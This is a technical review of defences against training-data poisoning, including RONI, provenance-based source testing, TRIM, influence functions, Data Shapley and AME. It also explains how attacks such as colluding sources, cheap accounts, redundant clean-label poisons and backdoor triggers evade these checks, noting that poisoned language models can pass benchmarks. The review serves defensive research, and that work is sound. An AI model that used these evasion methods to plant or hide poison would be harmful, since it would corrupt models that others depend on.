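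Without a defence, the attack reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The provenance defence needed at least 120 trusted points to beat having no defence, and by 280 its results had levelled off close to those of a model trained with all the poison removed. With the 2018 calibrated threshold, it needed at least 100 points to beat having no defence and had levelled off by 380. Calibrated RONI did poorly in the 2017 experiment at every trusted-set size.

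A second experiment used a different attack and a model that distinguished handwritten 4s from 0s. The defence helped considerably with 90 trusted points, and its results levelled off at 150. But the training set had only 120 points, so a defender with 150 trusted points could train on those and ignore the untrusted data. Even in the main experiment, 280 clean points are probably enough to separate two classes by two features fairly well. Baracaldo and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model trained on the trusted set alone, so their results show that the defence can find poison, but not that a defender with so much clean data gains anything by keeping the untrusted data.

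They also varied the number of compromised devices and the amount of data from each. Some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

| Points per device | Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defence | Provenance defence | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.32 | 68.44 | 80.18 | 73.47 |
| 10 | 50% | 84.61 | 50.00 | 67.01 | 50.00 |
| 10 | 70% | 76.90 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
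| 50 | 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
| 50 | 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 |
| 50 | 50% | 92.47 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 10% | 92.87 | 87.82 | 87.99 | 90.09 |
| 70 | 50% | 92.63 | 50.00 | 71.97 | 50.00 |

Once the attack had reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 50%, which is what random guessing achieves with two classes, the provenance defence usually recovered much of the lost accuracy, while RONI recovered almost none.

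Weak attacks gave the opposite result. With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43%, while RONI raised it to 89.04%. With 70 points per device, the defence made almost no difference and RONI again did better. This is probably because the defence discarded honest devices. Each mistake by RONI discards one point, while each mistake by this defence discards 50 or 70. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that the amount of data tested at once should be chosen carefully, because large false positives do so much harm.

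The evidence is mixed for attacks that control at least half the devices. In a separate experiment with 100 points per device, neither defence improved the model against such attacks. The researchers explain that the models trained with and without a segment both learn mostly from poison, so comparing them is not very informative. In the table, which covers smaller segments, the provenance defence still helped when 50% of devices were compromised. With 50 points per device, it did better at 50% (83.25%) than at 20% (72.84%). A defence shouldn't work better against a larger attack, so the higher figure is probably due partly to chance. In 2018, the team reported gains even with 70% of devices compromised, using 100 points per device, 300 trusted points and the calibrated threshold.

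They also suggested, but did not test, splitting the trusted set in two, training on one half with and without the suspect source, and evaluating on the other half. This addresses the problem more directly because the other untrusted sources can't distort the comparison, however many of them an attacker controls.

### When sources collude, or send some good data

The 2017 defence assumes that sources are independent, which may not hold when one attacker controls several. A year later, Baracaldo and colleagues showed how two devices could defeat the version without trusted data. They again used 200 legitimate points. Device A added 40 points at x = 5 and device B added 40 at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0, which moved the boundary to 4.54. To test A, the defender removed its points from both the training and the evaluation data, and the boundary shifted back towards 0. B's points then counted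 as errors, so accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and A appeared to be a valuable source.

B can also frame an honest device by placing points just beyond the shifted boundary, so that removing the honest device seems to help. In both cases B's own points look like ordinary poison, and the defence did catch B in the simulations. The proposed remedy is to recheck every device whenever the defence finds a poisoned one. This can increase the number of tests for k devices from about k to about k², so a thousand devices could need as many as a million tests. Testing the most suspicious devices first should reduce that number. A trusted set prevents this particular attack, because no source contributes to the evaluation data.

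All the device experiments also assumed that compromised devices send only poison and uncompromised devices send only good data. A real attacker could send both from the same device. The test measures a segment's net effect, so a device that sends 90 useful readings and ten harmful ones might pass. If it fails, the defender loses the 90 useful readings too. The same problem arises with an account that an attacker took over last week, since most of its history is genuine. Dividing the data by several provenance features at once, such as account and date, would separate the good period from the bad. The IBM team mentions segments based on several features as a direction for research.

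Another option is to reduce a source's influence instead of removing it. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small trusted set by a measure called discrepancy. It is the largest difference, over all the models the defender might train, between a model's average error on the source's data and its average error on the trusted data. With dᵢ for the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ for its number of examples, they choose weights αᵢ that are never negative, sum to 1, and make this as small as possible:

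α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + λ√(α₁²/m₁ + α₂²/m₂ + …)

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours using as much data as possible, and λ sets the balance between them. If a share q of a source's examples is poison and the rest resemble the trusted data, the source's discrepancy is q times that of pure poison. A source that is one-tenth poison therefore gets a much smaller penalty than one that is all poison. The method doesn't require any assumption about how many sources are corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert also made the comparison missing from IBM's experiments, and report that their method consistently did better than training on the trusted set alone or on all the data.

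*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) uses the same measure without a trusted set, by comparing each source with all the others. Honest sources resemble one another, so the method accepts them. Colluding sources can also resemble one another, so this kind of approach depends on honest sources outnumbering them.

### When new sources are cheap

An attacker would find it difficult to outnumber honest sources if each source is a physical sensor on someone else's property, but much easier if each is an online account. Baracaldo and colleagues give Twitter accounts as an example of a usable provenance feature, reasoning that an attacker can probably manipulate only a small portion of them. But Suciu and colleagues assume in one of their attacks that the attacker runs a network of Twitter accounts bought on the black market or stolen.

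An attacker can undo the benefit of grouping by creating new accounts. If the attacker spreads 200 poisoned examples over 200 accounts, each segment contains one poisoned example, and the defender has to detect the effect of removing it from the full training set. That is harder than RONI's task, since RONI trains on a small sample. The defender can instead group accounts by something harder to vary, such as location or device firmware version. But those groups contain more legitimate data, so wrongly rejecting a group discards more of it, and the attacker's share of any one group may be too small to change the result.

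## 2017–2018: Poison that leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged

Testing examples in groups makes a small harm easier to measure, but only if the harm affects accuracy on clean data. According to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), older, indiscriminate attacks were easy to detect because they lowered test accuracy. In 2017 and 2018, researchers published several attacks that barely changed test accuracy.

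### One input or one trigger

A targeted attack causes an error on one input that the trusted set probably lacks, and even if the set included it, a single error would barely change validation accuracy. A larger trusted set is more likely to include the target, but one error then lowers accuracy by less. The defender could compare individual outputs instead, but these also change for reasons unrelated to poisoning. When Suciu and colleagues attacked an image classifier, some attacks that worked in one training run failed in another because their software didn't always process the examples in the same order.

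More clean data don't help detect a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. Poisoned language models can pass ordinary benchmarks for the same reason. Adding yellow stickers to the test photographs would reveal the backdoor in the 2017 traffic-sign classifier, but the defender would have to know or guess the trigger.

In both cases, the trusted set doesn't include the input that the poison affects. Even with that input, testing examples one at a time misses some poison, because each poisoned example is harmless without the others.

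### Two poisons that hide each other

Suppose that the trusted set does contain the attacker's target, a photograph of a dog. The training data include two poisoned images labelled "cat" that resemble this photograph, as the model measures resemblance, more than any clean image does. The next most similar images are all clean and labelled "dog". One simple classifier copies the label of the most similar training image. Another takes a majority vote among the three most similar. Their answers depend on how many of the two poisons they learn from:

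| Poisons in the training data | Copying the most similar image | Vote among the three most similar |
|---|---|---|
| None | dog | dog |
| One | cat | dog |
| Both | cat | cat |

RONI tests a suspect example by adding it to a training set. When that set is clean, the test compares the first row with the second. This exposes either poison if the defender uses the copying classifier. With the voting classifier, each poison alone is outvoted two to one and has no effect, so RONI accepts both. Once both are in the training set, they outvote the one remaining dog example.

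The source test from 2017 removes suspect data from the full training set. If the two poisons come from different sources, the test compares the third row with the second. It now works with the voting classifier, because removing either poison restores the correct answer. With the copying classifier, removing one poison changes nothing because the other is still the most similar image, so neither source appears harmful.

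Removing examples one at a time therefore fails to reveal redundant poison, and adding them one at a time fails to reveal poison that works only in combination. Running both tests doesn't solve the problem, because with three such poisons and the voting classifier, adding one to clean data changes nothing, and neither does removing one from the full set.

There are too many combinations of training examples for the defender to test them all. A training set of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that testing every group of ten from just 100 examples would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group.

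Statisticians met the same problem in data nobody had tampered with. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, trace it to 1980 work on "masking", in which one outlier hides the effect of another. The remedy proposed then was to remove the most influential point, refit the model and repeat. Huang and colleagues compared several methods for checking whether dropping less than 1% of the data would reverse a linear regression's conclusion, and only this stepwise method passed all their tests.

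Stepwise removal can still fail. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point isn't among the three that together change the fitted line most. Stepwise removal takes that point out first and can't put it back, so it misses the right three. Their algorithm finds them, but it works only for a restricted class of estimates, such as the slope in certain regressions. Stepwise removal would also fail with the copying classifier above, because neither possible first removal has any effect.

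Influential points can also make ordinary ones look influential, which statisticians call swamping. In simulations in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016), swamping pushed the false-positive rate of a test that checks points one at a time close to 100%. The approach used in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) averages an example's effect over many random subsets of the data, some of which lack its duplicates.

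### StingRay

The targeted attack that Suciu and colleagues used against micromodels is called StingRay. They designed it to leave several things unchanged. The poisoned examples keep labels that look correct and resemble ordinary examples, each has little effect alone, and together they barely affect the model's overall performance. The researchers measured this last property with a ratio:

performance ratio = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model

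A ratio of 1 means that the attack did no general damage. Performance here is accuracy or, where one class is rare, a score that combines precision and recall. The results below are for an attacker who knows everything about the system, so they are close to a worst case:

| System | Average number of poisons | Attacks that succeeded | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
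| Android malware detector | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Exploit predictor | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Data-breach predictor | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The attack on the image classifier reduced its accuracy. The clean model was about 78% accurate, so a ratio of 0.97 means a loss of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Suciu and colleagues found that the model had also started to misclassify other images similar to the target. An operator who compared accuracy before and after the update might have noticed the drop, but the comparison wouldn't have shown which images caused it. The attacks on the malware detector and the exploit predictor caused almost no such drop.

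### RONI with and without a known target

Suciu and colleagues tested two versions of RONI against StingRay. The first assumes that the defender has no clean data to test on. It initially rejects only the most harmful examples, then lowers the threshold for rejection in stages. Each stage should leave the training data cleaner, so the remaining poison has a smaller effect.

The second version, target-aware RONI or tRONI, assumes that the defender has already discovered one misclassified input and knows its correct label. It ignores general accuracy and measures only the effect on that input:

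1. Draw several small subsets of the training data, such that a classifier trained on each one labels the target correctly.
2. Add the suspect example to each subset and train new classifiers.
3. Count the share of the new classifiers that get the target wrong.
4. Reject the example if this share exceeds the threshold.
5. After testing every example, lower the threshold and repeat.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defence undid, followed by the performance ratio afterwards:

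| System | RONI | tRONI |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 0%, 0.98 | 15%, 0.98 |
| Exploit predictor | 0%, 0.97 | 40%, 0.67 |
| Data-breach predictor | Timed out | 20%, 0.96 |

Neither version was practical for the image classifier, because each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks. RONI also timed out on many of the malware attacks, so those results cover only 97 of them.

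This version of RONI had no trusted set, so its zeros don't show how it would have done with one. But the attacks on the malware detector and the exploit predictor left overall performance within about 1% of normal, so RONI would have had little damage to detect even with a perfectly clean set.

The tRONI results are more informative because the defence failed against most attacks even though the defender had exactly the input that the trusted set usually lacks. Suciu and colleagues explain that poisons can escape both versions if each has a small effect and they cause an error only in combination. The first step of tRONI probably makes this worse, because subsets that train a model to classify the target correctly will tend to contain little of the poison. Adding one more example is then like moving from the first row to the second in the dog-and-cat table.

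tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, where the attacks used few poisons and the attacker couldn't change some of the features. Each poison therefore had to do more of the work. Even there, undoing 40% of the attacks cost a third of the system's performance.

### Why no threshold works well

In the 2008 spam experiment, a threshold on their effects could perfectly separate attack emails from ordinary spam. StingRay's poisons can have effects as small as those of ordinary examples, which makes them impossible to separate this way.

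To examine this on the malware detector, Suciu and colleagues sorted the poisons by how much harm the attacker expected each to do alone. Both versions of RONI missed most of the poisons with a small expected effect, though tRONI detected more than RONI did. Lowering the threshold increased RONI's detections roughly in proportion, but it also increased false positives. An attacker can respond by using poisons with even smaller effects. But the attacker's estimates are imperfect because they come from a sample of the training data, and RONI sometimes caught a poison that the attacker had expected to pass.

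*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) reports the same trade-off in a system that lets parties who don't trust each other jointly train a model. When half the participants sent poison, the system removed attackers sooner as its RONI threshold was lowered from 5% to 0.5%, but it also produced more false positives. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

A strict threshold still makes the attack harder, because the attacker generally needs more poisons when each one is weaker. Most of StingRay's failures against the malware detector occurred when the attack reached its limit of 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

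### RONI and TRIM on regression

RONI can also fail against an indiscriminate attack, the kind it was designed to stop. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They added 4% to 20% poison to three datasets, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices. They measured damage by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values.

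On the house prices, the attack multiplied one model's error on clean data by about 60. In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed patients' predicted doses by a median of 139% for one common type of regression. Yet in one case the model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence.

Jagielski and colleagues explain that RONI suits spam filtering because a single email can contain a whole dictionary, whereas one point in a regression usually has little effect. The poisoned points also resembled the genuine ones. Another likely cause is that RONI's validation set of 50 points could itself contain poison. If a fifth of the data is poison, a random sample of 50 contains ten poisoned points on average, and training on more poison can improve the model's score on those points. The experiment didn't include a clean validation set, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

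Their own defence, TRIM, uses no trusted set. Suppose there are N examples, of which p are poisoned, and let n = N − p. TRIM looks for n examples that a single model can fit well together:

1. Fit a model to n examples chosen at random.
2. Measure that model's error on all N examples and keep the n with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new model to those n examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

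TRIM can drop many poisoned points in each round, so it doesn't depend on any single one having a measurable effect. In all the tests on two common types of regression, its error was at most 1% higher than that of a model trained without poison. In the most extreme comparison, RONI's error was about 71 times TRIM's. TRIM was also faster, averaging 0.02 seconds on the house price data, compared with 15.69 seconds for RONI.

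TRIM needs the number of poisoned examples, though, which a real defender rarely knows. Its mathematical guarantee also has a gap. Let a = p/n, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, and assume that a is less than 1. For ordinary regression, the best possible choice of model and examples satisfies this bound on some set containing a share 1 − a of the clean data:

error on that set ≤ (1 + a/(1 − a)) × error of a model trained only on clean data

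If a is 0.2, the error is at most 1.25 times the clean model's on 80% of the clean examples. The bound doesn't cover the other 20%, so an attack on a particular group could do all its damage there. TRIM also may not find the best choice.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) later tested TRIM against attacks on groups of similar inputs, using classifiers instead of regression models. TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned examples. In one set of attacks on a face classifier, it reduced the loss of accuracy in the worst-affected group from 48 percentage points to zero, but in another group the loss rose from 24 to 26 points. To show how TRIM can fail, the paper describes a group with 20 genuine examples and 30 poisoned ones. The model learns to fit the poisoned examples, so the genuine ones have the largest errors and TRIM discards them.

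### Catching general damage without knowing the attack

Validation is still useful against indiscriminate attacks. Suciu and colleagues consider RONI generally effective against them, because an attacker who wants as many errors as possible has reason to use harmful examples. When each example does too little harm to detect on its own, as in the regression experiments, a defender can compare models trained with and without the whole batch of new data. This comparison requires no knowledge of the attack, and a 60-fold increase in error would be obvious on a clean validation set, although the defender would still have to find the poison or reject the batch.

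A classifier's loss can also reveal damage that the number of errors misses, because it measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers and can rise before any answer changes. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) tested both measures in federated learning, where many devices train models locally and a server combines them. Using 100 validation examples, the server rejected the local models that most increased either the number of errors or the loss. Rejecting models by loss worked well in some cases, but such defences can also remove honest models and make the combined model worse.

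### Starting from a known incident

To use tRONI, a defender must know what the attacker wants misclassified, which *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists as a limitation. This rules out screening data before training, but the defender can still use it in an investigation afterwards if someone reports a suspicious error, because that error provides the target that the trusted set lacked.

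Such investigations can test examples in groups. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts from a misclassified input, then repeatedly clusters the training examples and prunes groups to find the poisoned ones. The paper found that this method and another did less well when the training data were unbalanced.

The defender also has to decide which errors are worth investigating, and can notice an attack only after it has succeeded at least once. The image classifier in the StingRay experiments got about 22% of images wrong without any attack, so a wrong answer on its own is weak evidence of poisoning.

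### Choosing validation data for the inputs that matter

A defender often knows which errors would do the most harm, even without knowing what an attacker plans. For example, a company could keep a validation set of emails from its main suppliers and measure its spam filter's accuracy on them separately. The company has to guess the likely targets, but it can run this test without knowing of any attack.

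Measuring accuracy separately for important groups can reveal poisoning that barely changes overall accuracy. In one attack on census data in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. If such a group made up 1% of a trusted set, the drop would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.15 percentage points. On a separate set of 200 examples from the group, the model would make about 29 more errors.

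The paper also gives a theoretical reason to involve people. It proves that no purely automatic defence can stop every attack of this kind on models that decide about each group using only that group's data. For instance, if a group has 50 genuine examples and an attacker adds 50 similar ones with the opposite label, the data alone may not show which half is genuine, but a few labels that someone has checked can. The theorem doesn't apply to every model, and the paper's own attacks never reduced a group's accuracy to zero.

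A carefully annotated validation set is expensive, however, and the defender has to know which groups an attacker might choose. Narrower targets are harder to cover. For example, a company can collect typical emails from a supplier, but not the particular bid that a competitor wants to block next month. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) treated it as an open question whether a small trusted set could defeat attackers without making the defender reject clean data unlike anything in the set.

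Testing a model on important inputs doesn't reveal a backdoor unless those inputs contain the trigger. Some investigation methods try to reconstruct the trigger from several inputs that have activated it. A defender without such inputs needs a test that doesn't rely on accuracy. Later detectors instead compare how a model represents suspect data with how it represents clean examples.

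## 2017–2022: Estimating an example's effect without retraining

RONI's retraining was practical for a spam filter that counts words, but not for large neural networks. From 2017 onwards, researchers looked for ways to estimate an example's effect on a model with less computation. Some methods use a model that is already trained. Others train many models on random parts of the data and use each one to assess every example. A third group adjusts how much each example counts during a single training run.

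### Influence functions

Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters, until the average loss over the training examples is close to its minimum. Removing one example changes this average slightly, so the parameters that minimize it also shift slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this shift without retraining. They adapted a technique that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller problems, some with only 24 data points.

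For a model trained on n examples, the estimated effect of removing example z on the loss for a trusted example v is:

change in loss on v ≈ (1/n) × g(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

- g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It contains one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. If the model already fits z well, these numbers are small and removing z changes little.
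- g(v) is the gradient of the loss on the trusted example.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of z into a shift of the parameters. The shift is small in directions where the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place.
- The superscript T means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up.
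- The factor 1/n reflects the share of z in the average loss.

A negative result means removing z would lower the trusted loss, so z is harmful. To use a whole trusted set, the defender averages g(v) over the examples in the set.

Suppose a training set has nine clean values of 0 and one poisoned value of 10. The model has a single parameter θ, which it predicts for every input, and its loss on a value x is (θ − x)²/2. After training, θ is the mean of the ten values, which is 1. If the trusted value is 0, the trusted loss is 0.5. Retraining without the poisoned value would set θ to 0 and lower the trusted loss to 0.

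For the influence estimate, the gradient is θ − x, which is 1 for the trusted value and −9 for the poison. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H is 1 and the estimate is:

(1/10) × 1 × 1 × (−9) = −0.9

The estimate for the poison has the right sign but is too large, since a loss of 0.5 can't fall by 0.9. The ranking is still useful. The estimate for each clean value is +0.1 (the true figure is about +0.117), so only the poison is estimated to be harmful.

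Most of the error comes from treating the trusted loss as a straight line. The formula estimates the shift in θ as −0.9, close to the true −1, and moving θ from 1 to 0.1 would lower the trusted loss by 0.495. But the formula multiplies the shift by the slope at θ = 1, and the loss curve flattens as θ approaches 0. The approximation works best for small changes, so it is poorly suited to removing a strong poison, which changes θ a lot.

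### Cost and accuracy

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. They approximate the product of H⁻¹ and g(v) once, through a series of steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. After that, estimating the effect of each training example takes only its own gradient and one multiplication.

They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression with 55,000 training images, the two matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its trained parameters instead of from scratch, which probably made the match closer.

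They also tried the method on wrong labels, flipping 10% of the labels in a spam collection with 4,147 training emails. They ranked each email by its influence on the loss for that same email, which required no trusted set, and simulated a person checking emails from the top of the list. This found the flipped labels sooner than checking emails at random or in order of training loss. Because the flips were random, the test doesn't show how well the ranking would work against an attacker who chooses examples carefully.

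Influence functions can also help investigate a known error. Koh and Liang took 20,000 training records of diabetic patients, removed all but four of the children, and trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

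An attacker can use similar mathematics to decide how to alter a training image. A classifier of dogs and fish, trained on 1,800 images, correctly classified 591 test images. When each of these was attacked separately, an invisible change to one training image reversed the model's answer for 57% of them, and changing ten training images reversed it for all but one.

### When removing one example changes nothing

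Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one example would miss redundant poison, where the remaining poisoned examples keep the attack working. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* demonstrates this with 20 CIFAR-10 images that carried a trigger. Only two of them were among the 190 examples with the highest influence scores. When the researchers retrained the network without individual examples, removing many of the poisoned images had nearly as little effect as removing clean ones. In a similar attack with 50 poisoned images, the model stayed just as confident in its wrong answer after the researchers removed a random half of the training data.

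A better test therefore has to vary the rest of the training set as well.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the examples join the training set one at a time in a random order. The Data Shapley value of an example x is the change in performance when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

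value of x = average of [V(S with x) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of examples that joined before x, and V(S) is the performance on held-out data of a model trained on S. Harmful examples have negative values. Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a constant factor, this is the only formula that meets three conditions:

- An example that never changes performance has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference have the same value.
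- If performance is the sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

Averaging over orders deals with both problems in the earlier example of two poisons that turn a dog into a cat. Suppose that the clean data are already in place and the two poisons join in either order:

| Classifier | When the first poison joins | When the second poison joins | Average share of the harm per poison |
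|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar image | dog becomes cat | no change | 1/2 |
| Vote among the three most similar | no change | dog becomes cat | 1/2 |

Each of the two poisons is added first in half of the orders, so each receives half the blame with either classifier. With three poisons and the voting classifier, the second one added changes the answer, so each receives a third. Data Shapley also varies which clean examples are included. This changes the numbers, but each poison still receives some of the blame.

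An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders in which to add the examples. They stop adding examples once performance is close to that of the full training set, and count the remaining examples in that order as having no effect. A faster version takes one small training step per example, so each order requires only one pass through the data.

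They tested the method on labelling errors rather than crafted attacks, using a spam filter with 600 wrong labels among 3,000 emails and two image classifiers, each with 100 wrong labels among 1,000 images. Values computed on 1,000 separate examples ranked the mislabelled data near the bottom in all three cases. Removing one example at a time worked reasonably well on one image classifier, but did only about as well as random checking on the other and on the spam filter.

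In another experiment, 400 held-out images labelled by experts served much like a trusted set. The researchers collected 1,155 images of skin lesions through a web search and valued each one by its effect on accuracy on those 400. Deleting the images with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8% on another 400 expert-labelled images.

Data Shapley can also value whole sources, but a negative value isn't evidence of tampering. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham patients with and without the disease didn't differ significantly in age. They suspected that this unusual patient population explained the negative value.

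### The average marginal effect

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* generalises the Shapley value to an average marginal effect (AME), which allows more control over the sizes of the random subsets. For some behaviour of the model, such as its confidence in a particular wrong answer, let U(S) be the strength of that behaviour after training on S. Then:

AME of x = average of [U(S with x) − U(S)] over random subsets S that do not contain x

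If the share of data in S is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the AME equals the Shapley value. The researchers instead use a short list of shares and estimate the AME of every example together:

1. Pick a share p from a list such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and include each training example with probability p.
2. Train a model on this subset and record how confident it is in the wrong answer.
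3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the confidence from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is proportional to its estimated AME.

The LASSO regression sets most coefficients to zero, which suits cases where only a few examples matter. If k of N examples have an effect, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k log N. To limit false alarms, the method also adds imaginary examples that played no part in training to the regression, and accepts a real example only if its coefficient stands out from theirs.

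The method found the following poisons, starting each time from an input that the poisoned model had misclassified. "Fine-tuned" means that the researchers briefly continued training an existing model on each subset instead of starting again:

| Data | Poisoned | Training | Models, approximately | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 10 of 4,960 images | From scratch | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
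| CIFAR-10, trigger | 20 of 49,970 images | From scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 50 of 50,000 images | From scratch | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 50 of 50,000 images | Fine-tuned | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, trigger | 5 of 5,025 web sources | Fine-tuned | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, trigger | 11 of 1,000 groups of users | Fine-tuned | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

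Precision is high throughout, so a defender would delete little clean data. Low recall is a bigger problem. At 54.4% recall, about 23 of the 50 poisoned images would remain, and 20 were enough for a working attack in the other CIFAR-10 experiment.

The method still takes a lot of computing. At the reported 108.5 seconds per model, training 12,500 models from scratch would take almost 16 days. Fine-tuning took 7.9 seconds per model, so 18,700 models would take about 41 hours. A defender can reuse the models to investigate other errors, but has to decide how many to train without knowing k, whereas the researchers knew the number of poisons. The defender also needs a misclassified input to start from, as with tRONI.

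Grouping by date and account reduces the number of models needed. In another test, the researchers sorted 307,159 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review, and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of the groups. They first looked for suspicious groups and then for suspicious reviewers within them. With 1,588 models, this found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers at nearly 100% precision. The ungrouped method found none with the same number of models.

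### Weights that follow the trusted loss

A defender can also lower the weight of harmful examples during training. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that this requires clean validation data. Without it, a defender can't tell whether a high training loss comes from a wrong label or from a rare but correct example, such as an emergency vehicle among ordinary cars. Ignoring high-loss examples discards both kinds, and giving them more weight reinforces the labelling errors.

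Neural networks learn in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. At each step, the method of Ren and colleagues works out how giving a training example slightly more weight would change the loss on the trusted set. With g(v) now the average gradient on trusted examples, the weight of example i is proportional to:

max(0, g(v)ᵀ g(i))

The training step then uses these weights, scaled to sum to 1. The product is like the influence formula without the Hessian, recalculated throughout training. In the example with ten training values, the product is 1 for each clean value and −9 for the poison. Each clean value therefore gets a weight of 1/9 and the poison gets 0, so the next step moves θ towards 0.

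The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training, far less than retraining for every example. Ren and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no step increases the trusted loss. The proof does not cover inputs unlike those in the trusted set, so an image with a trigger that no trusted image contains may keep its weight. They tested the method on wrong labels and unbalanced classes, not deliberate attacks.

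*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network of 100 hidden units that takes an example's training loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The method adjusts this network to lower the loss on clean data. When many labels were wrong, the network learned to give less weight to examples with a high loss, and when some classes were rare, it learned to give them more. The defender therefore didn't have to choose between the two rules in advance.

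However, the weight depends only on the loss, so a clean-label poison that the model fits easily would count as much as a genuine example with the same loss.

### Changing labels to match trusted items

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018) presents an algorithm called DUTI, which starts from trusted examples that the trained model gets wrong. It searches for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model predict the trusted labels correctly, then passes the changed items to a human expert as possible errors.

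DUTI considers changes to many labels together, so it can find wrong labels that cause an error only in combination. But the smallest change may leave some poison in the data. In the dog-and-cat example, relabeling the more similar poison as "dog" is enough to correct either classifier, so the other poison remains. The expert is also likely to miss clean-label poison.

A model can also get a trusted example wrong for reasons other than errors in the training set. The model may be too simple for the true pattern, as when it draws a straight boundary between classes that are separated by a curve, or the training data may contain few examples like the trusted one. The trusted examples also have to provide information about the errors in the training set. DUTI could handle training sets of a few thousand examples, much smaller than most image collections.

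### Scoring updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can test each contributor's model update on clean data that the server holds. *Zeno* (2018) treats every update as suspect and scores it by how the loss would change if the server applied it. The server then ranks the updates and uses those with the best scores, because judging each one separately would probably reject honest contributors. The method is designed to tolerate any number of faulty contributors, even a majority. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* uses a similar test, the error-rate test described earlier, which it models on RONI. It concludes from its attacks that servers need new defences.

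### Reliability in large networks

Research since Koh and Liang has cast doubt on influence estimates for deep networks. *IMU* (2025) summarises experiments by Basu and colleagues in which the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and their accuracy depended heavily on the network's depth, width and other design choices. It adds that some later work has defended using the estimates.

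*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews the reasons for the mismatch. The formula assumes training has reached the lowest possible loss, which large networks rarely reach. It also assumes retraining would start from the finished model, but a network trained from scratch can end up with quite different parameters. Averaging over several trained networks helps with the second problem. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) attributes further errors to sharp curvature of the validation loss around the trained parameters. Curvature of the trusted loss also caused most of the error in the example with ten values.

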